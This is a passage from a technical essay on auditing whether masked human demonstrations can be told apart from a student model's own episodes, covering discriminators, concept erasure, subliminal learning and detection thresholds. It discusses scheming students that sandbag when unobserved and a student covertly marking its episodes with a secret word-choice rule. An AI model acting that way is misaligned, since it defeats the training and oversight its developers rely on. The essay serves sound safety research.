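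Li and colleagues' method of choosing questions carries over better. They kept four questions from Needham and colleagues and added 16 of their own. For each judge, they used a fifth of the transcripts to test every combination of up to five questions. No question suited every judge, and using the same set for all judges lowered the AUC by up to 0.08. Twenty questions give 21,699 such combinations, so some will look good by chance. An auditor should therefore choose the questions on one set of episodes and report the AUC on another.

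Every judge also scored real-use transcripts written by Claude as more realistic than those written by other models, and which model wrote the transcript explained 11.25% of the variation in scores. An audit could go wrong in the same way if it used episodes from a more convenient model instead of the student.

Asking the question may make a judge more suspicious of every transcript. Li and colleagues prefer AUC to accuracy because AUC stays the same if all the scores rise equally. They also assume that the judge answers honestly, which nobody has tested in this setting. That assumption is especially doubtful in an audit of the student, because Roger and Greenblatt's scheming student would have a reason to hide that it can tell the sources apart.

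### Why a prompted pass is weaker evidence

If a prompted model and a fine-tuned one both score 50% on the same 1,000 episodes, the sampling error is the same, but the prompted model is more likely to have missed a difference. Panickssery and colleagues found that Llama 2 could not tell its summaries from those of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 when only prompted. After fine-tuning on examples from 500 articles, Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 both recognised their own summaries in over 90% of pairs, and the ability carried over to a second set of news articles. The summaries therefore contained differences that Llama 2 had missed when prompted.

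A model may even have the information and not use it in its answer. *Perplexity* measures how unexpected a text is to a model. Llama-3-8B-Instruct assigned much lower perplexity to its own texts than to human texts in all four of Ackerman and Panickssery's datasets. But its answers barely correlated with this difference, and it usually identified its own texts less accurately than perplexity alone would have. Training, however, strengthens any use of the difference that improves the student's predictions, whether or not the student would report the difference if asked.

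Desai and colleagues provide the best argument for prompting, since the frontier models they prompted matched trained detectors. But those detectors, unlike Sun and colleagues' classifiers, were built for general use rather than trained on the two particular sources being compared.

When a prompted model does separate the sources, the evidence is as good as from any other discriminator, because every discriminator's score gives a lower bound on TV. Prompting is also cheap. GPT-6.1 Sol cost $27 per 1,000 documents averaging about 750 words. It makes sense to use prompted models first to reject bad masks, and to fine-tune a discriminator before accepting a mask.

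### Fine-tuning a copy of the student

To test what the student could learn, the auditor copies the student's weights and trains the copy to output "human" or "model" after each labelled episode. The auditor then measures the copy's AUC on demonstrators and tasks that were not in its training data. Afterwards, the auditor should delete the copy and never show the student the labels, because they would teach it what the mask is meant to hide.

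A copy of the student starts with everything the student has learned about its own output. An outside model has to learn the student's habits from the labelled episodes alone, and there will usually be too few human episodes for it to learn the subtle habits. The difference between Llama's chat and base versions suggests that a model's experience with its own output can matter a great deal. Subliminal learning, in which hidden traits pass between models that share a starting point, is another reason to use an exact copy.

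Fine-tuning also makes it harder for the student to hide what it can detect. The auditor knows the right label for every training episode, so training penalises every wrong answer, including deliberate ones. A score near chance is inconclusive, because there may have been too few episodes to learn from. Planting a known trace in the same number of episodes shows whether the fine-tuned copy could have learned to detect at least that trace.

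### The student's own probabilities

A student assigns a probability to each token in an episode. The *surprise* of a token is minus the logarithm of its probability, so unlikely tokens have high surprise. To run the test, the auditor feeds each episode to the student in its usual format and adds up the surprise of the tokens that the person or model produced, leaving out the task and the tool results.

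An outside discriminator has to estimate both parts of the likelihood ratio P(x)/Q(x), but the student can calculate Q(x), the probability of the episode under the model source. Given the task and the tool results, Q(x) is the product of the student's token probabilities. The calculation is exact only if the student sampled from those same probabilities and nobody rewrote its episodes afterwards.

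The auditor needs no human episodes to check whether the student wrote a text. *Entropy* is the average surprise of the next token under the student's probabilities. If the student wrote the text by sampling from those probabilities, surprise minus entropy averages zero. For human text, the average is usually positive. Suppose the difference has a standard deviation of 1 nat per token, where a nat is a unit of surprise based on natural logarithms. An average excess of 0.1 nats over 1,000 tokens then gives a total of 100 nats, about three standard deviations above the total of zero expected for the student's own text.

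*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) found a related effect in five chat models tested on their own and each other's answers to 20 prompts. Each model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and reached 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token at about 70 billion. A base model did not show it. In one model, the effect at first appeared only when the text was in the assistant's turn, so the auditor should put every episode where the student's own actions would normally be. These experiments used simple prompts and compared models with each other, so the size of the effect on long human episodes is unknown.

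Text can have low surprisal under the student without being the student's own work. G. found that famous passages also had very low entropy, because the model had memorised them, but that the model correctly classified them as not its own. In an audit, a standard software licence that a person pasted into a file would also have low surprisal. A better score compares the student with a second copy trained on masked human episodes. The copy estimates P(x), so subtracting the student's log-probability from the copy's estimates the log likelihood ratio. The copy must not have been trained on the episodes being scored.

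Because the student cannot predict human actions perfectly, this test will nearly always find some difference, and the auditor should report its size.

### A probe on the student's activations

A *probe* is a small classifier, often linear, that receives a model's internal activations instead of the text. The auditor runs each labelled episode through the student, records the activations at chosen layers and tokens, and trains the probe to predict the source. Results may vary by layer, so the auditor should choose the layer using separate episodes. The student's weights do not change, and it does not have to answer any question.

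A probe can find information that the student has computed but does not report, and that no outside model has access to. G. and Lindsey compared a chat model's activations in conversations where it had written the assistant's turns with its activations in conversations where another model had written them. The activation directions that tracked surprise and entropy were almost unrelated in the two cases, although the format was the same. In research on evaluation awareness, Li and colleagues cite Nguyen and colleagues (2025), whose linear probes on the activations of Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could distinguish tests from real use.

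The student's stated answer may come from a different process. G. and Lindsey asked a model whether someone had prefilled the beginning of its answer. They could reverse its verdict by changing its stored representation of the question, which encoded its planned answer. The part of this change along the surprise and entropy directions had no effect on the verdict. A student could therefore answer "I can't tell" while other parts of the network still respond to the source.

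A successful probe shows that the information is present in the student's activations, but not that it affects what the student does. G. and Lindsey found that pushing the activations along most of the entropy directions barely changed the model's output, whereas pushing them along the surprise directions did change it. Ackerman and Panickssery found a direction in Llama-3-8B-Instruct that could make it claim or deny having written nearly any text. An auditor can similarly push the student's activations along the probe's direction, towards "human" or "model", in the middle of an episode and check whether the student's next actions change.

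## Why passing a weak discriminator says little about a stronger student

Suppose a word-count classifier, a fine-tuned encoder and a prompted language model all score about 50% on the masked episodes. This shows that these discriminators, with the training data they had, found no difference they could use. The student may be much stronger than any of them and could still tell every human episode from its own.

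### Distinguishability for a class of discriminators

The total variation distance (TV) considers every set of episodes, but a limited discriminator can't pick out every set. A linear classifier on word counts, for instance, can only pick out the episodes whose weighted sum of word counts exceeds a cutoff. For a class F of discriminators, the distinguishability TV_F is the largest value of P(A) − Q(A) over the sets A that some member of F can pick out. TV_F never exceeds TV, and adding discriminators to F can raise it but not lower it. If the best linear classifier separates the sources by 0.02, a neural network might separate them by anything from 0.02 to 1.

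A pass does not even prove that TV_F is small, because the trained classifier is only one member of its class. Another member might discriminate better, and training may have had too few episodes to find it.

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) define *usable information*, which measures in bits how much a given class of predictors can learn from the data. The calculation starts with the best predictor in the class that has to guess the source without reading the episode, and takes its average surprise at the right answer. It then does the same for the best predictor that can read the episode. Usable information is the difference between the two:

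usable information = H_F(source) − H_F(source | episode).

With equal numbers of human and model episodes, a predictor that doesn't see the episode can do no better than assign 50% to each source, so the first term is one bit. Usable information then lies between 0 and 1 bit, and enlarging the class of predictors never lowers it. If the class contains every possible function, usable information equals ordinary mutual information.

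Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message. Someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt it, so by the ordinary measure it contains as much information about the sender's plans as the plain text does. But ordinary language-processing functions can use almost none of that information until the message is decrypted, which shows that computation can create usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) similarly notes that a neural network's internal representations can contain a lot of information about a label in a form that a simple predictor cannot use. Processing an episode through many layers might likewise let a student use a trace that a shallow classifier cannot.

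Xu and colleagues also prove that a limited sample is enough to estimate usable information for a class of predictors, provided the class is not too flexible. An upper limit for a class is therefore much easier to obtain than an upper limit on TV, but the guarantee is still weak for an audit of normal size. For predictors whose probabilities stay between 1% and 99%, one of the two error terms in their bound is 0.79 nats for 1,000 episodes at 95% confidence. The source label contains only 0.69 nats (one bit), so the bound rules out no possible value. With 100,000 episodes, the same term falls to 0.08 nats.

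Cryptographers use a stricter standard, calling two sources *computationally indistinguishable* only if no discriminator with realistic computing time can do more than negligibly better than chance. This covers discriminators nobody has invented yet, and cryptographers usually derive it from the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard, as with the pseudorandom word choices that Sadasivan and colleagues discussed. An audit of masked episodes has no hard problem to rely on, so its results apply only to the discriminators the auditor tried and, with less confidence, to others like them.

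### Two bits that look random

Suppose a mask removes every difference except for two small habits in code. One is whether strings have single or double quotes, and the other is whether comments end in a full stop. Each is a fair coin toss in both sources, but the two habits go together differently:

| Quotes | Full stop after comments | Human episodes | Model episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single | No | 50% | 0% |
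| Double | Yes | 50% | 0% |
| Single | Yes | 0% | 50% |
| Double | No | 0% | 50% |

An auditor who checks one habit at a time will find no difference. Logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, adds up a weight for each habit and converts the total to a probability. Each habit is equally common in both sources, so the best weights are zero and the classifier gives every episode a 50% chance of being human. Any other weights also give an AUC of 0.5. If both weights are positive, for example, one human combination ranks above both model combinations and the other ranks below both, so exactly half of all human-model pairs are in the right order.

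A discriminator that also checks whether the two habits agree classifies every episode correctly, so the total variation distance is 1. A small neural network could learn this rule from a few dozen episodes.

A linear score can still separate some episodes here. If the auditor counts the habits and labels an episode "human" only when it has both double quotes and full stops, the rule catches half of the human episodes and mislabels no model episodes, for a balanced accuracy of 75%. Logistic regression misses this rule because it gives every episode the same score. This is another reason to look at several cutoffs and not only at the AUC.

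Larger combinations are harder to find. Suppose human episodes contain an even number of five particular habits, and model episodes contain an odd number. Any four of the five then look like independent coin tosses in both sources. Among 1,000 possible habits there are about 500,000 pairs, but more than 8 trillion groups of five. A discriminator with more computing power, or better guesses about where to look, could find a combination that a weaker one missed in the same episodes.

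### Removing a concept from embeddings

The same effect has appeared in real data in research on *concept erasure*. Researchers try to remove one attribute, often gender, from the embeddings of words or texts while changing as little else as possible. They then train classifiers to recover the attribute.

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) prove that no linear classifier can improve on a constant guess if and only if every group has the same average embedding. (They measure improvement by the kind of loss that classifiers minimise in training, so the 75% cutoff above does not contradict them.) The two habits meet this condition. The paper's method makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible. On short biographies, it reduced a linear classifier to chance at predicting gender, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.3%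 to 77.3%.

The guarantee covers only linear classifiers. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example with two groups of two points each, where a curved boundary still separates the groups after the method has run.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) measures how much nonlinear classifiers can recover, using embeddings of single words whose associations lean male or female. Its erasers target several kinds of *kernel* classifier, which can draw curved boundaries by comparing examples with a chosen measure of similarity. Before erasure, every kernel classifier predicted gender with over 99% accuracy.

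| Eraser built against | Accuracy of that classifier afterwards | Accuracy of a small neural network afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 54% | 97% |
| Polynomial | 59% | 97% |
| Gaussian | 69% | 97% |
| Laplace | 75% | 97% |
| Sigmoid | 49% | 97% |
| Equal mix of all five | 49% | 97% |

Each eraser hindered the classifier it was built against, but none hindered the neural network. An eraser built against one polynomial classifier did not even protect against polynomial classifiers with different settings, which reached 98%.

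Ravfogel and colleagues also found no clear order of strength among the classifiers. After linear erasure, the sigmoid classifier scored 49%, below the linear classifier's 54%, even though a sigmoid kernel is nonlinear. An auditor who chose the sigmoid classifier as the "stronger" test would have passed data that a small neural network could classify almost perfectly.

Later erasers do better. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) tried several nonlinear classifiers on each set of erased embeddings and reported the highest accuracy. With the best earlier methods, that accuracy was still 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. Their own method, Obliviator, reduced it to chance on all three of their datasets by reducing a general measure of statistical dependence. But they had to estimate this measure from samples, and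 the evidence of success is again that certain classifiers failed. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) reports that its method makes the attribute harder to recover as it keeps fewer embedding dimensions, so stronger protection can also remove other information.

Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can reliably protect an attribute against all nonlinear classifiers without damaging the data, unless they know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the attribute could be encrypted in the data. The auditor of a mask doesn't know in detail how people produce episodes.

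These results show that traces can survive erasure, but not how often they will survive masking. Linear erasure changes an embedding as little as possible, so we should expect nonlinear traces to survive. A rewriter replaces whole sentences and might destroy many such traces by accident. But masking is also more constrained, because it has to leave text that makes sense and a program that runs, while an eraser can adjust hundreds of numbers freely.

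### Passing overall and failing within groups

A linear classifier can also miss a difference that a simple breakdown of the results would reveal. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that an overall AUC of 0.5 can hide good discrimination within subgroups. If people write longer episodes than the model on coding tasks and shorter ones on writing tasks, length alone could have an AUC of 0.9 on coding, 0.1 on writing and 0.5 overall. The student is given the task, so it could use length in both cases. The auditor should therefore report results for each type of task as well as overall.

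He and colleagues tested this on photographs of faces, with 85 pairs of attributes and four image models. After linear erasure had equalised the overall averages, the erased attribute was still detectable among pictures that shared the other attribute. They also proved that if two attributes are associated, an edit that keeps linear information about one cannot hide the other from linear classifiers both overall and within each group. Suppose people succeed more often than the model and the episode shows whether the attempt succeeded. If the mask is then adjusted until a linear classifier scores at chance overall, a linear classifier can still tell people from the model among the successes, the failures or both.

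They also warn that a linear classifier fitted to the same data as the eraser gets an AUC of exactly 0.5 by construction, so this result is no evidence about new data. Likewise, a mask designed on one set of episodes must be tested on others.

### Subliminal learning

In *subliminal learning*, a model picks up a trait from training data in which nobody can find it. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They kept only the answers made up entirely of correctly formatted numbers, then fine-tuned a student on them. The student was a copy of the original model without the instruction, and its preference for owls rose substantially.

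The study appeared in *Nature* in April 2026. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), students of GPT-4.1 teachers named the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, compared with 12% when the teacher had no favourite. Traits also passed through code and written reasoning. A teacher trained to behave harmfully passed on harmful behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

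Cloud and colleagues could not reliably detect the traits in the data, either with prompted language models or by giving a model examples in its prompt. They also found no sign of the traits when they read many examples themselves. The traits passed from teacher to student mainly when both came from the same base model. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano affected another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o influenced each other, probably because both started from the same checkpoint, a saved stage of training.

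A theorem in the paper helps explain this. If the student and teacher start from the same weights, a small enough training step on the teacher's outputs, whatever their subject, moves the student towards the teacher. So the numbers may have meant little to an outside reader but could still affect a model with the same starting weights.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found the effect fragile in open models. LoRA fine-tunes a model by keeping its original weights fixed and training a correction to them. The *rank* of the correction limits how complex it can be. In Qwen2.5-7B, wolves appeared in 8.9% of answers about favourite animals before training. After training on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, that share was 1.0% at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32 and 10.3% at rank 512. When the researchers trained all the weights, the effect disappeared.

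Context mattered as much as rank. The figure was 50.4% when the test used the same system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) as training, and 12.9% without that prompt. The finding may not apply to the GPT models, where the effect was strongest and most consistent. Nief and colleagues could not examine those models because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

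Learning a trait from data is different from recognising who produced the data. The student was never asked to identify which lists of numbers came from the owl-loving model, and it might not have been able to. The experiment shows that lists from two versions of one model differed in a way that affected training but that prompted classifiers missed. The search for that difference relied on prompting and reading, so the experiment doesn't show that a trained classifier would have missed it too. The result therefore supports fine-tuning a copy of the student as a discriminator before accepting a mask, but it is weak evidence that such a discriminator would fail.

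A human demonstrator has no starting weights in common with the student, so the demonstrator's habits should not spread in this way. But a model that rewrites the demonstrations could pass on its own traits if it shares the student's base model. Using a rewriter from another model family would reduce that risk, but it might also mask the demonstrations less well. In the experiments on inserted reasoning described earlier, Anthropic's models noticed inserted text more often when a different model had rephrased it.

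### Messages that the discriminator cannot see

The hidden signal in subliminal learning was an accident, but Jessica Taylor warned in Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators* (2016) that an imitator might put signals into its work. She considered an imitator trained to fool a discriminator. If people always submit photographs of cat drawings, the imitator could submit similar photographs with messages hidden in them. A discriminator that cannot detect the messages will rate the imitation as perfect.

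In Christiano's game with Hugh and Eva, Arthur's task is to fool a discriminator. Ordinary imitation training instead scores the student on the probability it assigned to what the person did. Taylor thought this avoids the problem because a student gains nothing by adding a message.

But a scheming student might mark its episodes so that it could recognise them later. For example, it could choose between "also" and "too" by a secret rule that depends on the previous sentence, and the choices would look random to anyone else. A human episode with 30 such choices would fit the rule by chance only about once in a billion times, so the student could be almost certain whether an episode was its own. A mask could not copy the rule into human episodes, because nobody else would know it. Rewriting the student's own actions during the episode might destroy the mark. Nobody seems to have shown that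 current models can mark a long episode reliably. A copy of the student would probably have the best chance of detecting the mark, because it has the same weights.

### Whether free labels are enough

Roger and Greenblatt are more optimistic about finding a strong discriminator. The remedy in *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning* requires human-written chunks short enough that their source can't be identified. Developers choose the length by training AIs to tell human answers from AI answers. Roger expects it to be easy to get a model's best performance on this task because the developers always know the right answer.

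This test has an advantage over most safety tests because every wrong answer counts against the model in training. When people ask a model whether a research plan is good, they may not know the answer, so a scheming model could deliberately do badly without anyone noticing. Roger also reports experiments on models trained to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. On tasks with answers of around a hundred tokens, one to four demonstrations of good performance seemed to remove most of the deliberate failures. So if a student can already recognise its own episodes, a modest number of labels should bring out that ability.

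Labels are less helpful when the model hasn't yet learned what to look for, because they show which answers were right but not which of the 8 trillion groups of five habits to examine. Sun and colleagues gave all their classifiers the same labels, and some still did much worse than others. These labels take no extra work to obtain, but people must first produce the episodes.

The argument is therefore strongest for the model the developers already have, because they can fine-tune it on the episodes and measure what it learns. They can't do this with a more capable student that doesn't exist yet.

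### A student without labels

In ordinary training, the student has no labels showing which episodes came from people. A copy trained with those labels has a much easier task, since every training step pushes it towards whatever separates the two sources. If even this copy stays near chance, a student of the same ability that has seen the same episodes should do no better.

The comparison is fair only if the copy is trained on about as much data as the student will be. Suppose the auditor has 2,000 human episodes for the test, and the developers later train the student on 200,000. Judging by how much Sun and colleagues' classifiers improved with more data, 2,000 may be too few to show what the student could eventually learn. The student will also have far more of its own episodes to learn from than any audit includes.

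A student may not need labels either, because its own token probabilities may already partly separate the episodes. It might then infer what the two groups are from what it has read about how developers train models. Developers can give the copy more data and retest it as training proceeds, but they can't be sure that labels always outweigh the student's other advantages.

### Telling the sources apart without acting on it

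A student may be able to tell the sources apart but never act on the difference, just as a model's activations can contain information that has no visible effect on its behaviour. An audit that tests whether the sources can be told apart could reject many masks that would have been safe in practice, if only a scheming student would exploit the difference.

This is probably true for many of today's models and small traces. But developers want a mask because they don't know whether the student is scheming. If they accept a visible difference because they think the student won't use it, they are still relying on its good intentions.

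A student could also behave differently in its own episodes without planning to. Nief and colleagues found that a preference learned under one system prompt mostly disappeared without it, although nobody had trained the model to distinguish the two cases. A trace in the human episodes might work like that system prompt. The student would then act as carefully as the demonstrators when the trace is present and less carefully in its own episodes, where it is missing. Their experiment concerned favourite animals, and nobody seems to have tested whether careful work can depend on a human trace. An auditor could test this by adding the trace to some of the student's own episodes and checking whether the student continues those better than the rest.

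### Extending the curve to a stronger student

If the future student is not available for testing, the auditor could measure the AUC of several weaker discriminators and extend the trend. Suppose four language models, each ten times larger than the last, have AUCs of 0.52, 0.54, 0.57 and 0.60. A straight line fitted to these points predicts an AUC of about 0.65 for a model a hundred times larger than the largest.

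Even if the line is right, the prediction is imprecise. With 500 human and 500 model test episodes, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.018. If each discriminator had its own test episodes, the 95% range for the predicted AUC would be about 0.59 to 0.71. This range allows only for sampling error. The true curve might also bend, and eventually it must, because an AUC cannot exceed 1.

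It is also unclear how to rank the discriminators by strength. General capability predicted strength well for Desai and colleagues' prompted models, but size and age did not reliably predict it for trained classifiers, and Ravfogel and colleagues could not rank their kernels at all. The auditor could instead rank discriminators by the weakest planted trace each can find.

A flat curve is more dangerous than a noisy one because it looks reassuring. In the example of the two habits, ten increasingly large linear classifiers would all have an AUC of 0.5, but the first discriminator to check whether the habits agree would have an AUC of 1. Ten similar discriminators therefore provide little more evidence than one. A rising curve is more informative because it shows that a difference exists and that better discriminators are finding more of it. If the AUC is still climbing at the strongest discriminator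 available, the auditor should not approve the mask for a stronger student, even if every score is within the limit.

No published work seems to have tested such forecasts on masked episodes, but an auditor can run a small test. Before trying the strongest available discriminator, the auditor records a prediction of its AUC based on the results from the weaker ones. If the prediction is far off, the curve is no basis for predictions about a future student. An accurate prediction supports extending the curve by about one more step of the same size.

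### Data that outlive the models that checked them

Human demonstrations are expensive, so developers will want to keep using them. Episodes recorded and masked this year may train a student several years from now, long after the discriminators they passed have become obsolete. Encrypted messages have a similar weakness, since an opponent can store them and wait for better decryption methods.

Discriminators can improve greatly in a short time. An auditor using GPT-4o, from 2024, might have concluded that the human and AI prose in Desai and colleagues' documents was nearly indistinguishable, but Claude Fable 5.2, from late 2026, could usually tell them apart. However, those documents were not masked demonstrations.

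The model episodes also go out of date. A mask makes human episodes resemble the work of a particular student, and the next student may write differently. If people had imitated phrases that an older model often used, a newer model could use those phrases to tell the human episodes from its own. The auditor therefore needs new episodes from each new student, even if the human episodes have not changed.

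Publishing the data creates a further risk. A later model's general training data might include the masked episodes, along with a paper that explains the mask and describes the episodes as human. The model could then recognise the episodes from memory, however well the mask hides their style. Developers who plan to reuse demonstrations should keep them and the details of the mask out of public datasets. They should also record which student and discriminators each pass applies to, and repeat the audit before training a new student on the same episodes.

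## How much distinguishability is acceptable

An audit needs a threshold, set in advance, for how well a discriminator can do before the mask counts as having failed. No published standard seems to set one for masked human demonstrations. *An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning* comes closest, saying that models trained to tell the sources apart must never do so "very confidently", but it doesn't quantify that phrase.

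Privacy researchers have worked on a similar question for longer. *Differential privacy* adds random noise to published statistics so that nobody can tell with much confidence whether a particular person's record was in the data. Its users have not agreed on a number either. *Centering Policy and Practice* (2024) finds no consensus on best practice, from risk assessment to governance. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025) sets out how to judge such guarantees. Its publisher, the US standards agency NIST, says that a lack of standards can make the technology hard to use well. Without an agreed standard, an auditor has to choose a rule and defend it.

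Suppose that under one mask, 1% of model episodes contain a phrase that no person writes, and model and human episodes are otherwise indistinguishable. The best discriminator labels an episode "model" only if it contains the phrase, so it is right about 1% of model episodes and all human ones, a balanced accuracy of 50.5%. Its AUC is 0.505, because it ranks 1% of model episodes correctly against every human episode and ties on the rest. Both scores are close to chance, yet anyone who knows the phrase can identify the episodes containing it with certainty.

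The other mask leaves a slight tendency toward longer sentences in all of the model's episodes. Sentence length is normally distributed with the same spread in both sources. The AUC is 0.60, but no single episode is enough to identify its source.

| Rule, with an example limit | Rare phrase | Faint habit |
|---|---|---|
| No significant difference in 1,000 episodes | Pass | Fail |
| Equivalence test: accuracy shown to be below 55% | Pass (50.5%) | Fail (57%) |
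| AUC of at most 0.55 | Pass (0.505) | Fail (0.60) |
| At most 0.5% of model episodes detected at 0.1% false positives | Fail (1.1%) | Pass (0.3%) |
| Likelihood ratio for "model" of at most 10, except in 0.1% of model episodes | Fail (1% exceed it) | Pass (almost none exceed it) |
| Student at most 99.9% sure of "model" when 1% of episodes are human | Fail (100% sure) | Pass (almost never exceeded) |

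Rules based on averages accept the phrase and reject the habit, while rules based on confident identifications do the opposite. The phrase is worse if the student is scheming, because the student can use the phrase to recognize exactly when it can fail on purpose without being corrected.

### Significance tests and equivalence tests

Under the easiest rule to apply, a mask passes if the classifier two-sample test finds no significant difference. A pass guarantees very little, because an auditor can pass almost any mask by collecting few episodes. With 100 test episodes, a discriminator with a true accuracy of 55% fails to reach significance about three times in four. But an auditor who collects 100,000 episodes will fail masks over differences that no student could use.

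An *equivalence test* reverses the burden of proof. The auditor chooses a threshold, such as 55% accuracy, and passes the mask only if the upper 95% confidence limit on the discriminator's accuracy is below it. With 100 episodes, that confidence limit is about 8 percentage points above the observed accuracy, so the discriminator must score under 47% for the mask to pass. Even a perfect mask would pass only about one time in four. With 1,000 episodes, the gap shrinks to 2.6 points and a perfect mask passes about 93% of the time. Small tests are harder to pass under this rule, so the auditor has a reason to collect more data.

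Neither test detects the rare phrase. In a test with 500 episodes from each source, about five model episodes will contain it. Because accuracy is averaged over all 1,000 episodes, 27 would have to contain it for the accuracy to be significantly above 50%. A test restricted to the episodes with the phrase would do better, because if both sources used it equally often, all five would come from the model only about 3% of the time.

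### Caps on accuracy and AUC

A cap on accuracy or AUC only weakly limits the share of model episodes that can be identified with certainty. If a share s of model episodes could not have come from a person, then the total variation distance (TV) is at least s and the best discriminator's AUC is at least 1/2 + s/2. A cap of 0.55 therefore allows 10% of model episodes to be identifiable with certainty, or almost 100,000 episodes if the student does a million tasks.

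The auditor could lower the cap to 0.5005, which leaves room for only 0.1%. But even if the observed AUC were exactly 0.5, the auditor would need about 1.8 million episodes from each source to show that the true AUC was below the cap.

The same problem arises in *membership inference*, where an attacker tries to tell whether a given example was in a model's training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) compares two hypothetical attacks. One is always right about a known 0.1% of users and guesses at random about everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time about any user. Both have the same balanced accuracy, but the second is useless, while the first reliably reveals whether each user in that 0.1% was in the training data.

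Real attacks show the same pattern. In *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020), one attack had a true-positive rate only 1.2 percentage points above its false-positive rate, for a balanced accuracy of 50.6%. But about 93% of the examples it flagged were training data. An auditor who capped balanced accuracy at 55% would have accepted this result.

Carlini and colleagues also ran many published attacks and a new one of their own against the same kind of image classifier. A *false positive* here is an example that the attack wrongly labels as training data.

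| What the attack uses | Balanced accuracy | Training examples detected at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| How badly the model predicts the example | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| A similar score, adjusted for each class of image | 59.5% | 0.1% |
| Unusual examples only | 53.5% | 2.2% |
| A likelihood ratio for each example (their own attack) | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The attack with the lowest accuracy made more confident detections than two attacks that were six points more accurate. Its average accuracy stayed near chance because it targeted only the few examples it could recognise.

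### Detections at a very low false-positive rate

Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting an attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1% or 0.001%. In an audit, a true positive is a model episode that the discriminator labels "model", and a false positive is a human episode that it labels "model". False positives matter because a scheming student needs high confidence that an episode is its own. An attack can be much better at ruling out training data than at identifying it. The simplest attack in the table was right about 48% of the 1% of examples it ranked most likely to be training data, and about all of the 1% it ranked least likely.

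At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, guessing detects 0.1% of model episodes. The rare phrase raises this to 1.1%, above the example limit of 0.5%. Such a cap directly limits what share of model episodes the discriminator can detect while rarely flagging human ones.

The cap can miss a giveaway that is rare enough to keep detections below the limit. A phrase in 0.3% of model episodes would raise detections to only 0.4%, and the mask would pass, although the student would be certain in every one of those episodes. The cap also covers only one point on the ROC curve, so the auditor should plot the whole curve on a logarithmic scale, as Carlini and colleagues do, to make the low false-positive rates visible.

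The main obstacle is the number of human episodes required. To show with 95% confidence that a cutoff has a false-positive rate below 0.1%, the auditor needs about 3,000 human episodes without a false positive. At an hour each, that is a year and a half of full-time work. Carlini and colleagues reduced a similar burden by fitting bell curves when they tested whether a model had been trained on a given example. They trained up to 256 extra models, half with the example and half without, and fitted one curve to each half's confidence in it. An auditor could fit curves to discriminator scores too, but curves fitted to ordinary episodes would not predict the small separate cluster of scores that a rare phrase produces.

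The base rate affects audits and membership inference in opposite ways. In *On the Difficulty of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2020) argue that high false-alarm rates make the attacks impractical, since most examples an attacker tests were not in the training data. By contrast, most episodes a student sees are its own. If 1% are human, a student that always guesses "model" is right 99% of the time, so even a poor discriminator's "model" verdicts will usually be correct.

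### A likelihood-ratio cap with a small exception

Differential privacy limits the whole curve. Its usual definition has two parameters, ε and δ, and requires that the probability of any event with a person's record in the data be at most e^ε times its probability without the record, plus δ. The same must hold with the two cases swapped. According to *We Need a Standard* (2025), a study of experts' views on how to describe such guarantees, ε measures how hard the two cases are to tell apart and δ covers the risk of a privacy failure in the worst case.

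For masked episodes, let R be the cap on the likelihood ratio in favour of "model". If the ratio exceeds R in at most a share δ of model episodes, then for every set A of episodes

Q(A) ≤ R × P(A) + δ,

where Q(A) is the share of model episodes in A and P(A) the share of human episodes. Whatever a discriminator's cutoff, its true-positive rate is then at most R times its false-positive rate plus δ. With R = 10 and δ = 0.1%, no discriminator could detect more than 1.1% of model episodes at 0.1% false positives. The cap has to apply to whole episodes, because likelihood ratios multiply as evidence builds up over an episode's length.

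If A is the set of episodes with the rare phrase, Q(A) is 1% and P(A) is 0, so the mask fails whatever the value of R unless δ is at least 1%. *Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees via Operationally Equivalent ε* (Terada, Ito and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "catastrophic failure" for cases where a test can make some detections with no false positives. The rare phrase is a failure of this kind, and a rule with any δ above zero cannot completely exclude such failures.

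There is no agreed value for a negligible δ. Terada and colleagues warn that an organisation can choose δ to make its ε look better, and if an auditor raised the exception from 0.1% to 1%, the rare phrase would pass instead of fail. Privacy researchers usually want δ to be far below 1/n, where n is the number of people in the data, because a system that published one person's complete record at random would satisfy δ = 1/n. An audit cannot get close to the smallest values in use. The US Census Bureau reported its 2020 redistricting data at δ = 10⁻¹⁰, and an auditor would need about 30 billion model episodes to show that so small a fraction exceeded a cap.

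The Census figures also show that reporting a single pair can mislead. On its own, the Bureau's ε of 19.61 hardly limits an attacker, because it allows likelihood ratios of up to about 330 million. But Terada and colleagues calculate that the Bureau's underlying guarantee was much stronger. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it limited detection to about 70%, as an ε of 4.25 would. An auditor can avoid this confusion by reporting the limit on detection at several false-positive rates.

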